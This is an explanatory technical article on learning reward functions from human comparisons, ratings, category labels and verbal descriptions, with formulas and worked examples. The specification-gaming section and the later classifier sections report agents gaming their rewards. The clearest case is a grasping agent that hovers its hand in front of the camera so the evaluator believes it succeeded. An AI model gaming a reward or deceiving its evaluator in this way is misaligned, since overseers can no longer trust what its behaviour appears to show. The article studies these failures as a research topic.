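# Ratings, category labels and verbal descriptions as human feedback for learning reward functions

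## How people's judgements of behaviour become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Ordinarily a programmer writes the formula for the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead watch the agent and judge what it does, and a second program learns a formula that fits their judgements. People usually judge by choosing between two short clips, but they can also grade a single clip, name the kind of behaviour it shows, or describe it in words. Each kind of judgement requires a different method for turning it into a reward.

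### A walker and its reward

Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, the manual page for a simulated test environment, describes a flat robot with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. The robot has to walk to the right. At any instant it is in some *state*, which the agent receives as 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, the speed at which each of these is changing, and the forward speed. An *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the joints. After 0.008 seconds there is a new state and the agent acts again. The *policy* is the rule, nowadays a neural network, that turns states into actions.

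A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, by default at most 1,000 steps (eight seconds) long. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. A clip of one or two seconds covers 125 to 250 steps. The *annotator*, whoever judges the behaviour, sees only the video.

The hand-written reward for one step is

$$r = h + v - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is 1 while the robot stays upright, $v$ is its forward speed in metres per second, and the last term is a small charge for strong torques. The agent tries to maximise the sum of $r$ along the trajectory, which is its *return*. A robot that stands still for the full eight seconds collects about 1,000 points, so the balance between the terms already matters. And even this short formula went wrong in practice: before version 5 of the environment, the code granted the upright point on every step, whether or not the robot had fallen.

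### Why learn the reward at all

Errors in a reward matter because agents exploit them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of agents that met an objective as written without achieving its intended outcome. One agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. Anyone who watched either clip would reject the behaviour, but might never have thought to write a rule against it. The main argument for learning rewards from people is that recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one.

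A *reward model* is a function that a learning algorithm fits to a modest number of human judgements. It then supplies a reward for every state and action, including the great majority that no annotator ever sees. This is more practical than asking people to demonstrate the task or give rewards live. Hardly anyone can demonstrate six joint torques on a body unlike their own. Giving rewards live would mean giving the walker 125 per second, over the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that such agents may need.

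A learned reward can go wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was given a grasping task and learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, so that the evaluator believed it had grasped the object. The judgements themselves were wrong, and more judgements from the same camera angle would not have helped.

### The comparison method

Two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made it work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and later work treats their version as its baseline.

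The system runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts. In the second, the system selects pairs of segments from the agent's behaviour, and an annotator picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The third keeps refitting the reward model to the answers so far.

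Comparisons have to be collected throughout training. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting them all at the start, using a *simulated annotator*, a program that compares clips using a true reward hidden from the learner. The policy then moved on to behaviour that the early clips had not covered. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

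To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of predicted rewards over the steps of clip $A$. The model gives the probability that the annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Suppose the walker's two clips have summed rewards of 3 and 2. The probability that the annotator picks the first clip is then $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) \approx 0.73$. If the sums were equal, it would be 0.5. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

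Training chooses the reward model that makes the actual answers least surprising, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the annotator chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and ½ for a tie, and $\mu_B = 1 - \mu_A$. Pairs marked "can't tell" are left out. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31. The second answer therefore has a larger effect on the model and pushes it to raise the rewards along the chosen clip and lower them along the other. The answer doesn't indicate which of the 125 or more steps accounts for the choice, so the model has to infer this from many overlapping pairs.

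The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Summed rewards of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine where zero lies. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the difference is large, but tired people still make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. That turns 0.73 into 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Current work still uses another assumption. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the standard model treats people as responding only to total reward and ignores which features they attended to.

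The 2017 results explain why the method caught on. Contractors read a sentence or two about each task, then compared clips of one to two seconds, typically answering in three to five seconds. For the walker, they were told to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved further right, and to break near-ties by height. With 700 human answers per task, agents on a set of simulated robot tasks came close to the performance of ordinary training on the true reward. Results were less even on Atari games, which took 5,500 answers, and on Qbert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Annotators spent between 15 minutes and five hours, depending on the task. The researchers themselves also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, though they saw no obvious way to write a reward for that behaviour. Each robot learning curve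 from human feedback comes from a single run, so the curves are better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because, in their experience on the project, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Their experiment on the question used a simulated annotator, which supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the numbers were hard to fit. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. These results are about fitting exact totals, so they are little evidence of whether a person can sort clips into "bad", "neutral" and "good", which is a far coarser task.

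### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose an annotator compares two clips of a walking robot, and both end with the robot on its face, one slightly further to the right. The annotator picks that one. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the annotator can't add that both clips are bad, and that the answer is a single bit, which doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was. Many answers together do carry information about the size of the difference, because under the Bradley–Terry model a large gap in reward produces near-unanimous choices and a small gap produces split ones. But no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of reward.

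A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. If one clip is faster and the other steadier, the annotator may have chosen the first because speed matters more, or because they didn't notice its wobble. For this reason, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue against asking only which clip is better overall, and let annotators name the qualities on which to compare. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had already proposed asking, with each comparison, which feature best explained the choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, give the example of a forager whose choice of one mushroom over another does not reveal whether colour, shape or weight decided it.

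A comparison also doesn't identify the kind of behaviour being shown. This hardly matters when the agent has one task, but it matters a great deal when the annotator wants a walker that can run, jump and balance on request. If the annotator compares a good run with a good jump, a vote for either ranks one wanted behaviour below another, while a tie gives them equal reward without recording that they differ. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) argue in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* that agents guided by comparisons often learn many ways of running forward and little else.

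### Other questions about the same clip

An annotator could be asked any of four questions about a clip in which the walker runs quickly to the right and drags a foot.

| Form of feedback | Question | Possible answer | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Is this clip better than that one? | Yes | Absolute quality, reason, kind |
| Rating | Is this clip bad, neutral or good? | Good | Reason, kind, order among "good" clips |
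| Category label | Does it show a behaviour you want, and which? | Running | How well the robot runs |
| Description | What is it doing, and what is good or bad about it? | It runs fast but drags a foot | How much each remark should count |

A *rating* grades one segment on its own. White and colleagues allow two or more classes, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) treats "bad", "neutral" and "good" as ordered steps. The reward model needs a different loss from the one used for pairwise comparisons, because there is no second segment whose predicted reward can be subtracted. The annotator also has no second segment to judge against, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that this puts the burden of consistency on the person.

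A *category label* names the behaviour. In Hussonnois and colleagues' procedure, the annotator first decides whether the segment shows any wanted behaviour, marks it "irrelevant" if not, and otherwise picks a category. The label "running" is true of both a sprint and a stagger, and it becomes a reward only once someone has decided that this part of the agent's repertoire should be running. A *description* is a statement in ordinary language. It is the most open of the four, which also makes it difficult to use, because a further step has to turn "drags a foot" into numbers.

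These answers differ in purpose as well as in format. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classify feedback by what the person intends, using the example of a household robot. Feedback is *evaluative* if it assesses what the robot did (the owner liked or disliked how it cleaned the table), *instructive* if it conveys what to do instead (use another cleaner), and *descriptive* if it gives more general information (wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner). Comparisons and ratings are both evaluative, though comparisons are relative and ratings are absolute. Category labels are harder to classify, because "irrelevant" judges the behaviour while "running" only names it. Free-form speech can serve all three purposes, so knowing that feedback is verbal is not enough to determine how an algorithm should interpret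 it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether descriptions are enough on their own to learn a reward model. Metz and colleagues treat descriptive feedback as a complement to other kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues count natural language among the forms that are sufficient alone, but treat narrower remarks about which parts of an observation are important as supplementary.

### Three meanings of cost

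Claims that one form of feedback is more efficient than another can refer to three different quantities: the seconds each answer takes, the number of answers needed before the policy reaches a given standard, and how often an answer departs from what the annotator actually wants. The number of answers needed depends on how much each one conveys. The counterparts of these quantities among the quality criteria of Metz and colleagues are ease, informativeness and precision, respectively.

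For the 2017 robot tasks, 700 answers at three to five seconds each would take 35 to 58 minutes. The model included an assumed, not measured, rate of one random answer in ten, which would make about one answer in twenty wrong even when one clip is far better. Errors also raise the number of answers needed, since correct answers have to outweigh the wrong ones. If a rating took two seconds and a comparison took four, but the agent needed three times as many ratings, the ratings would take 50% more time in total. A *feedback budget* can limit either the number of answers or the annotator's time, and which of two methods performs better can depend on which limit is used.

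Some groups now have pretrained models make the comparisons, also to reduce human effort, and *MAPL* (2026) describes this practice as spreading from language models to robots. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons generally easier for people to supply than ratings, but participants in White and colleagues' study found rating less demanding.

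## Formal models: from ratings and category labels to a reward

Learning from comparisons combines a formula for how probable each answer is under a candidate reward, Bradley–Terry, with a search for the reward that makes the actual answers most probable. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the search minimises

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid r)$$

The same search works for any kind of answer. Only the formula for $P$ has to change when an annotator says "good" or "running" instead of choosing between two clips.

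### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one form of $P$ for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does in response to a robot as a choice from a set of options. The person may see the options, as when comparing two clips, or the options may be implicit, as when someone switches a robot off but could have let it carry on.

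Only behaviour has a reward, and pressing a button is not robot behaviour. The scheme therefore includes a *grounding function*, written $\psi$, which translates each option into a trajectory. The probability that a person picks option $c$ from the set $C$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $r(\psi(c))$ is the total reward of the trajectory that $c$ stands for. The number $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one half the time if $\beta$ is 0, 73% of the time if it is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. Jeon and colleagues call feedback that fits this formula a *reward-rational choice*. A comparison fits directly, because the options are the two clips and each clip stands for itself.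 With $\beta = 1$ the formula is Bradley–Terry.

Reward and punishment buttons take more thought. Suppose someone watches the walker and presses +1 or −1. The obvious reading treats the number as the reward itself. But Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore let +1 stand for the trajectory the person saw, and −1 for the trajectory the person expected:

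$$P(+1 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\text{seen})}}{e^{\beta\, r(\text{seen})} + e^{\beta\, r(\text{expected})}}$$

If the clip is worth 3, the person expected 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of a +1 is 0.73. Later in training the walker has improved and the person expects 4, so the same clip gets a +1 with probability 0.27. An algorithm that took the presses literally would wrongly infer that this behaviour had become worse. The new reading, however, depends on what the person expected, which nobody records. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that an algorithm may learn a worse reward if it assumes the wrong set of implicit options.

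The scheme can combine formats. If the answers are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply, and each format can have its own $\beta$. A few hundred comparisons and a few hundred button presses can then train a single reward model.

Ratings with several grades don't fit the scheme well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible grades for a clip as the options, and every grade translates into that same clip. The formula above then gives each grade on a ten-point scale a probability of one tenth, whatever the reward is, so a rating would carry no information about the reward. The paper therefore sets the clip's total reward equal to its grade instead of modelling the rating as a choice. Category labels raise a similar problem, because an annotator who says "running" is reporting what the clip shows, and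 that answer doesn't maximise any reward.

### How reliable is the annotator?

Like Bradley–Terry, the choice formula assumes random errors that become rarer as the gap in reward grows. Jeon and colleagues justify this as the least committal assumption about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) object that most researchers set $\beta$ to 1 or another constant for every person and every format, although some kinds of feedback are much harder to give than others.

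Overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it. If an annotator never errs, the true reward explains the answers as well as any other candidate, whatever value of $\beta$ the algorithm assumes. But if two clips truly differ by 2 and the annotator mistakenly picks the worse one, that answer has a probability under the true reward of 0.12 when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.00005 when $\beta$ is 5. At the higher setting, a single mistake is enough to make the true reward look almost impossible. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

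Experimenters can measure $\beta$ by asking a person to give feedback according to a reward function the experimenters already know, then finding the value that best fits the person's errors. In simulated grid worlds, this worked much better than the default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with simulated people who made systematic errors because they undervalued the future or attended mainly to the most intense moments, though often much less than knowing the exact bias would have. It did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

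In a study with seven participants, fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations, where the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The experiments covered only demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands, so the case for giving ratings their own error rate is an argument by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because grading a clip and comparing two clips are different tasks.

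The choice of $\beta$ matters less when feedback comes in only one format and the reward model is an unrestricted neural network. Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the formula, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same probabilities. The value becomes important when something else fixes the size of the rewards, as the list of 1,000 candidate reward functions did in Ghosal and colleagues' grid worlds. It also matters when a second format trains the same reward model, because the ratio between the two values of $\beta$ then determines how much weight each format gets.

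### Regression on scores

The simplest way to learn from ratings is to treat each grade as a measurement of the clip's total reward. Metz and colleagues use grades $v$ from 1 to 10 and minimise the squared error over $n$ rated segments:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v(\sigma) - \sum_{t}\hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a segment and $\hat r$ is the reward model's prediction for one step. This follows the general recipe, assuming that a grade equals the total reward plus normally distributed noise.

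The method assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 9 to 10, which an annotator may not have intended. It also fixes the zero of the reward, which comparisons leave open, at whatever point the rating scale uses as zero. Metz and colleagues' segments last 50 steps unless the trial ends sooner, so a grade of 8 for a full segment requires an average reward of 0.16 per step. If the walker falls after ten steps and gets a 2, the average is 0.20, which is higher than for the good walk. A scale with only negative grades would have the opposite flaw. The average reward per step would always be negative, and a robot whose trial ends when it falls could improve its return by falling early.

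### The rating method of White and colleagues

White and colleagues avoid these assumptions by treating the grades as ordered classes and letting the data determine where one class ends and the next begins. With $n$ classes, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds up the predicted rewards along the segment, counting later steps slightly less. This gives the predicted return $\hat R$.
2. It rescales the returns so that the lowest among all rated segments becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the returns range from −4 to 16, a segment with a return of 6 has a *normalised return* $\tilde R$ of 0.5.
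3. It sorts the segments by normalised return and cuts the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per class, so that each interval holds as many segments as the annotator put in that class. If the annotator called 60 of 100 clips bad, 30 neutral and 10 good, the first boundary lies halfway between the 60th and 61st returns, and the second halfway between the 90th and 91st.
4. It calculates the probability of each class from the distance between the normalised return and the boundaries.
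5. It adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's actual ratings more probable.

The third step allows for differences between annotators, since a harsh judge and a lenient one will use the classes in different proportions. This step matches only the counts, so the 60 segments in the lowest interval may not be the same 60 that the annotator called bad. The last two steps have to make the two groups match.

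Write $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ for the boundaries of class $i$, counting from 0. The probability that the annotator puts the segment in that class is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

If $\tilde R$ lies between the two boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. The exponent is zero or negative for every other class, so the class whose interval contains the return is the most probable. The constant $k$ is similar to $\beta$ in that larger values imply more consistent ratings.

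Suppose there are three classes, "bad", "neutral" and "good", with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, and $k = 30$. For a segment with a normalised return of 0.5, the exponent for "neutral" is $30 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac16 \approx 0.83$. For "bad" and "good" it is $-30 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac16 = -2.5$. The exponentials are about 2.30 for "neutral" and 0.08 for each of the others, so the probability of "neutral" is about 0.93 and that of each other class about 0.03. With $k = 5$, the probability of "neutral" would be only 0.47.

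The loss is the cross-entropy, which here is the sum over segments of $-\log Q_i$ for the class the annotator chose. Labeling this segment neutral adds 0.07 to the loss. Labeling it good adds 3.40, and training raises the segment's predicted return. The table gives the probabilities for some other returns in the lower half of the range. The upper half mirrors it.

| Normalised return | "Bad" | "Neutral" | "Good" |
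|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 1/6 | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

White and colleagues argue for ratings mainly because they convey absolute quality, but the second step discards much of that information. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the normalised returns of segments of equal length, so this loss, like the comparison loss, does not determine the zero point of the reward. In effect, "bad" means low among the clips rated so far, and if all of them were rated bad, the ratings give no basis for ranking them. A rating still places a clip relative to all the other rated clips at once, rather than to just one as a comparison does.

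White and colleagues say that the probability of a class is highest when the return is in the middle of its interval. In the example, their formula gives this result for "neutral" but not for the lowest and highest classes. Multiplying out the exponent produces a term $-k\tilde R^2$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining terms make "bad" steadily more probable as the return falls to 0, as the table shows, and "good" steadily more probable as it rises to 1.

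Training pushes the returns of segments with the same rating closer together. With the boundaries held fixed, a segment rated "good" adds 0.067 to the loss if its return is 0.8 and 0.001 if it is 1, so the loss pulls every good segment towards 1, even if the annotator thought some were much better than others. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to distinguish segments within a class, and suggest using ratings first, then comparisons for refinement.

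### Using only the order of the classes

Kharyal and colleagues regard the bunching as a defect. They prove that the annotator's true reward need not minimise White and colleagues' loss, even if every rating is correct. They repeat the claim about midpoints in their proof, but the conclusion holds even if that claim is false, because the loss is still lower when returns are bunched.

Their alternative does not use the boundaries. The algorithm draws one segment from each class, ranks the segments by predicted return, and compares each segment's rank with its class number. If the segments rated bad, neutral and good (classes 0, 1 and 2) have predicted returns of 3, 1 and 7, their ranks are 1, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and class, $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.67$, and it falls to zero when the returns are in the right order. Ordinary ranks change in whole-number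 jumps and provide no useful gradient for training a neural network, so the method uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually with the returns.

If the ratings contain no errors, the ranks are exact, and the model can represent the true reward, then a reward function minimises this loss exactly when it puts the classes in the right order. The true reward is therefore a solution, but so is a reward that places every good clip only slightly above every neutral one. With noisy ratings, minimising the loss fits the average rating each clip would receive, so the order is still correct as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

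Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, raise a different objection, that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. The objection is fair for cross-entropy over unrelated categories but much weaker for White and colleagues' version, where all the classes lie along one line. In the example above, a segment with a return of 1/6 adds 3.4 to the loss if the annotator calls it neutral and 13.4 if they call it good, so the larger disagreement already counts for more. Wu and colleagues add a regression term whose target grows with the logarithm of the rating, and learn the balance between the two terms during training. The extra term may help for other reasons, such as by giving the reward a definite scale.

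### Success labels and the classifiers that learn them

In many robot tasks, two classes are enough. The peg is in the hole or it isn't. A success label is a two-class rating of an outcome, much like a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer. The usual approach is to train a *success classifier*, a network that looks at the current state, often a camera image, and outputs the probability $p(e \mid s)$ that state $s$ shows the successful outcome $e$. In *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, the reward can be the logarithm of this probability:

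$$r(s) = \log p(e \mid s)$$

A state with a 0.99 probability of being a success has a reward of −0.01. At a probability of 0.5 the reward is −0.69, and at 0.01 it is −4.6.

A classifier is reliable only on states that resemble its training examples, but the policy can reach other states. Agents exploit a classifier's errors, as they do those of a hand-written reward, by seeking out states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the severity of this problem depends strongly on the examples of failure. Preventing it completely would require examples of failure that cover the entire state space, which nobody can supply in advance.

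There are two common ways to supply them during training instead. A method called VICE, which *SERL* includes, adds every state the policy visits to the training set as a failure and then updates the classifier. A state that was wrongly rewarded soon stops earning reward. The policy's real successes are also labeled as failures, but the person's examples of success counteract those labels, so the classifier need not score real successes as failures. The 2019 paper instead has the robot ask a person about a modest number of states during training. This takes some of the person's time, but the added labels are correct.

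If a perfectly accurate classifier gives every unsuccessful state a probability near zero, a robot that has almost reached the goal gets about as little reward as one that hasn't moved. *MURAL* (2021) addresses this with a classifier that is deliberately less certain about unfamiliar states, so the robot gets some reward for exploring states it has not yet visited. This is close to the opposite of what prevents exploitation of the classifier, since unfamiliar states are also where undeserved rewards arise. To correct those rewards, *MURAL* collects the states the policy reaches as negative examples and retrains the classifier.

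*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that rewarding failures by mistake hurts learning considerably more than missing some successes. An agent can still learn if only some of its successes are rewarded, but it may learn to repeat a failure that earns a reward. A strict threshold on the classifier's score reduces mistaken rewards, though it misses more successes. In *PAKT* (2026), a robot performing four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg or a memory module, gets a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Each task has its own classifier because success looks different in each. This is manageable with four tasks, but an agent with a large repertoire would need some way to learn many kinds of behaviour from the same set of answers.

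### Category labels

Hussonnois and colleagues use one classifier for all the kinds of behaviour that the annotator wants, plus a category for irrelevant segments. A network $q$ gives each step one score per category. To predict the label of a segment, the algorithm adds up the scores for each category over all the steps and applies a *softmax*, which turns the totals into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid \sigma) = \frac{e^{\sum_t q(c \mid s_t, a_t)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\sum_t q(c' \mid s_t, a_t)}}$$

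This model uses the same sums and exponentials as Bradley–Terry, but it compares a single clip's totals across categories instead of comparing two clips' totals under one reward. Training again minimises the cross-entropy, which raises the scores of the category the annotator chose.

The predictor recognises behaviour but does not yet say which behaviour to reward. That depends on the *skill variable* $z$, an extra input that tells the policy which of its many behaviours to produce. In the experiments with simulated walking robots, $z$ is a list of 32 numbers. The last four act as a switch: one of them is 1 and the rest are 0, and the position of the 1 names one of four wanted categories. The other 28 are random, which leaves room for different ways of running or jumping. If $f(z)$ is the category that the switch names, the reward for a step is

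$$r_{\text{rel}} = \log \frac{e^{q(f(z) \mid s, a)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{q(c' \mid s, a)}}$$

Suppose the scores for one step are 2 for running, 1 for jumping and 0 for irrelevant. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probability of running is $7.39/11.11 \approx 0.67$. If the skill's assigned category is running, the reward is $\log 0.67 \approx -0.41$. If the assigned category is jumping, the probability is 0.24 and the reward is −1.41, even though the robot's state and movement are the same. "Irrelevant" is never the assigned category, so resembling irrelevant behavior can only lower a skill's reward.

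Assigning the categories in advance prevents every skill from settling on the easiest one. If the reward were the probability that a segment belongs to any wanted category, every skill could earn it by running, assuming running is the easiest to learn. Dividing the skills equally among the four categories means that a quarter of them have to jump to earn the reward, however hard jumping is.

The labels apply to whole segments, which last 25 steps in these experiments, but the reward applies to single steps. Suppose there are only two categories, and the score for running is 0.12 higher than the other score at every step. Over a segment the difference adds up to 3, which gives running a probability of 95%. At a single step the probability is only 53%, and the reward is −0.63 for a skill assigned to running and −0.75 for a skill assigned to the other category. A predictor that classifies segments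 almost perfectly can therefore give a weak signal at each step. The agent still learns from this signal because it adds up rewards over many steps.

In training, this reward is one of three:

$$r = r_{\text{exp}} + r_{\text{div}} + w\, r_{\text{rel}}$$

The first term rewards reaching unfamiliar states, and the second rewards behaviour that distinguishes the skills from one another. Neither term needs human feedback. The weight $w$ is the share of the feedback budget already used, so it starts at zero and reaches 0.5 after 700 of 1,400 labels. The agent therefore explores freely at first, and the labels gain influence as they accumulate.

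A policy could exploit the category predictor, as it could a success classifier, by finding odd movements that score highly as "running". The procedure partly guards against this. Before each round of questions, it discards the segments that the predictor classes as irrelevant and divides the questions evenly among the wanted categories. The annotator therefore sees mostly segments classed as wanted behaviour, and can mark any misclassified ones as irrelevant. The opposite error is harder to catch, because the annotator won't see a genuine jump that the predictor has classed as irrelevant.

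### Quality and kind

Ratings rank behaviour by quality. If an annotator rates one clip good and another bad, the agent should imitate the first, and the remaining task is to find numbers that preserve this ranking. Category labels do not rank behaviour, so the same label can raise or lower the reward for a movement, depending on the category assigned to the skill.

Within a category, the reward depends only on how certain the predictor is of the label, not directly on quality. In practice, annotators may still convey quality by marking poor examples irrelevant. For example, Hussonnois and colleagues' simulated annotator is more likely to label a segment "running" the more reward it earns on the running task, up to a threshold, and otherwise marks it irrelevant. A predictor trained on these labels will tend to score good running higher than poor running. This difference would disappear if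 the annotator labeled all running "running", however bad it was.

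## Formal models: from descriptions in words to a reward

Grades and category labels come from a short list written in advance, so a formula can give each possible answer a probability, but researchers cannot list every sentence an annotator might say. To update a reward from a description of a robot such as "it runs fast but drags a foot", an algorithm has to work out which parts of the robot's behaviour the words refer to and whether the annotator likes them.

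Researchers have tried four ways to turn verbal descriptions into a reward. One turns the words into weights on features of the behaviour, and another trains a classifier to judge whether behaviour matches a sentence. A third uses words only to explain a comparison. The newest gives the sentence to a large pretrained model, which supplies the reward. All four need to link words to the right features of the agent's state, and many of their failures come from this step.

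### From words to feature weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) assume in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a property such as "pink square", and a high weight means that the annotator wants it. The algorithm estimates the weights from ordinary chat messages:

1. It splits each message at punctuation marks and scores the sentiment of each piece with an off-the-shelf program. After rescaling, the scores run from −30 to 30.
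2. It classifies the piece as *evaluative* ("Good job"), *imperative* ("You should have gone to the living room") or *descriptive* ("I think yellow is bad"). These types closely match the evaluative, instructive and descriptive feedback of Metz and colleagues.
3. It finds the features that the sentiment is about. For evaluative feedback, these are the features of what the robot just did. For imperative feedback, they are the features of what it should have done, and for descriptive feedback, the ones the annotator named.
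4. It adjusts the weights to account for the sentiment.

The third step produces a list of numbers $f_j$, one for each feature, that add up to 1. The fourth is a linear regression:

$$\zeta = \sum_j f_j w_j + \text{noise}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sentiment and $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$. The algorithm starts with every weight at 0, give or take 5, and assumes little noise, so a single message can change a weight a lot. One annotator wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued", which had a sentiment score of +13. If this were the first message, it would raise the weight of blue squares from 0 to 12.7.

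Praise is less precise. Suppose the robot has collected three pink squares and two blue circles, and the annotator writes "Keep it up excellent", which received a sentiment score of +17. The algorithm splits the credit 0.6 to 0.4 between squares and circles, raising their weights to 18.9 and 12.6. If the annotator cared only about the pink squares, later messages have to undo the credit for the circles. The weights are also on the wrong scale, because no object in the experiment was worth more than 10 points. Sentiment measures how warm a message is, which is only loosely related to the size of a reward. The robot can still choose well as long as better objects end up with higher weights.

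To see how people teach, Sumers and colleagues paired 208 participants in a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without seeing their values. The other player, who could see the values, then sent feedback. Over ten rounds, the pairs produced 1,040 messages. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, so a system that accepted only commands would have missed most of the teaching. The players giving feedback tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

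The researchers built three artificial learners. The "literal" one follows the four steps above. The "pragmatic" one adds two assumptions about what people leave unsaid. It treats a message with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as approval. It also lowers the weights of features the annotator didn't mention, on the assumption that they are not worth collecting. The third, a small neural network, predicts the weights directly from the words and the collected objects. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the human games, plus copies of those rounds with the colours and shapes swapped.

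Another 148 participants then taught these learners live. Averaged over ten rounds, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0%, and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%. The comparison with humans is rough. They had the advantage of seeing their scores after each round, which the programs could not, but some of them ignored their annotators.

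The pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one by about 8 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 13), which is good evidence that omissions carry information in this game. But the researchers tuned the size of the penalty for unmentioned features to the same game. Such a penalty would be risky elsewhere, because someone who praises a robot for cleaning the table is not complaining about the chairs. The neural network handled praise, criticism and favourable descriptions, but it misread unfavourable descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

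### When a description teaches more than an instruction

When Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one type of message from the corpus, it scored 58% with descriptions, 50% with evaluations and 32% with instructions. Instructions were rare and hard to phrase in that game, so the gap might not appear in other settings. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give a more general account in *How to talk so AI will learn*.

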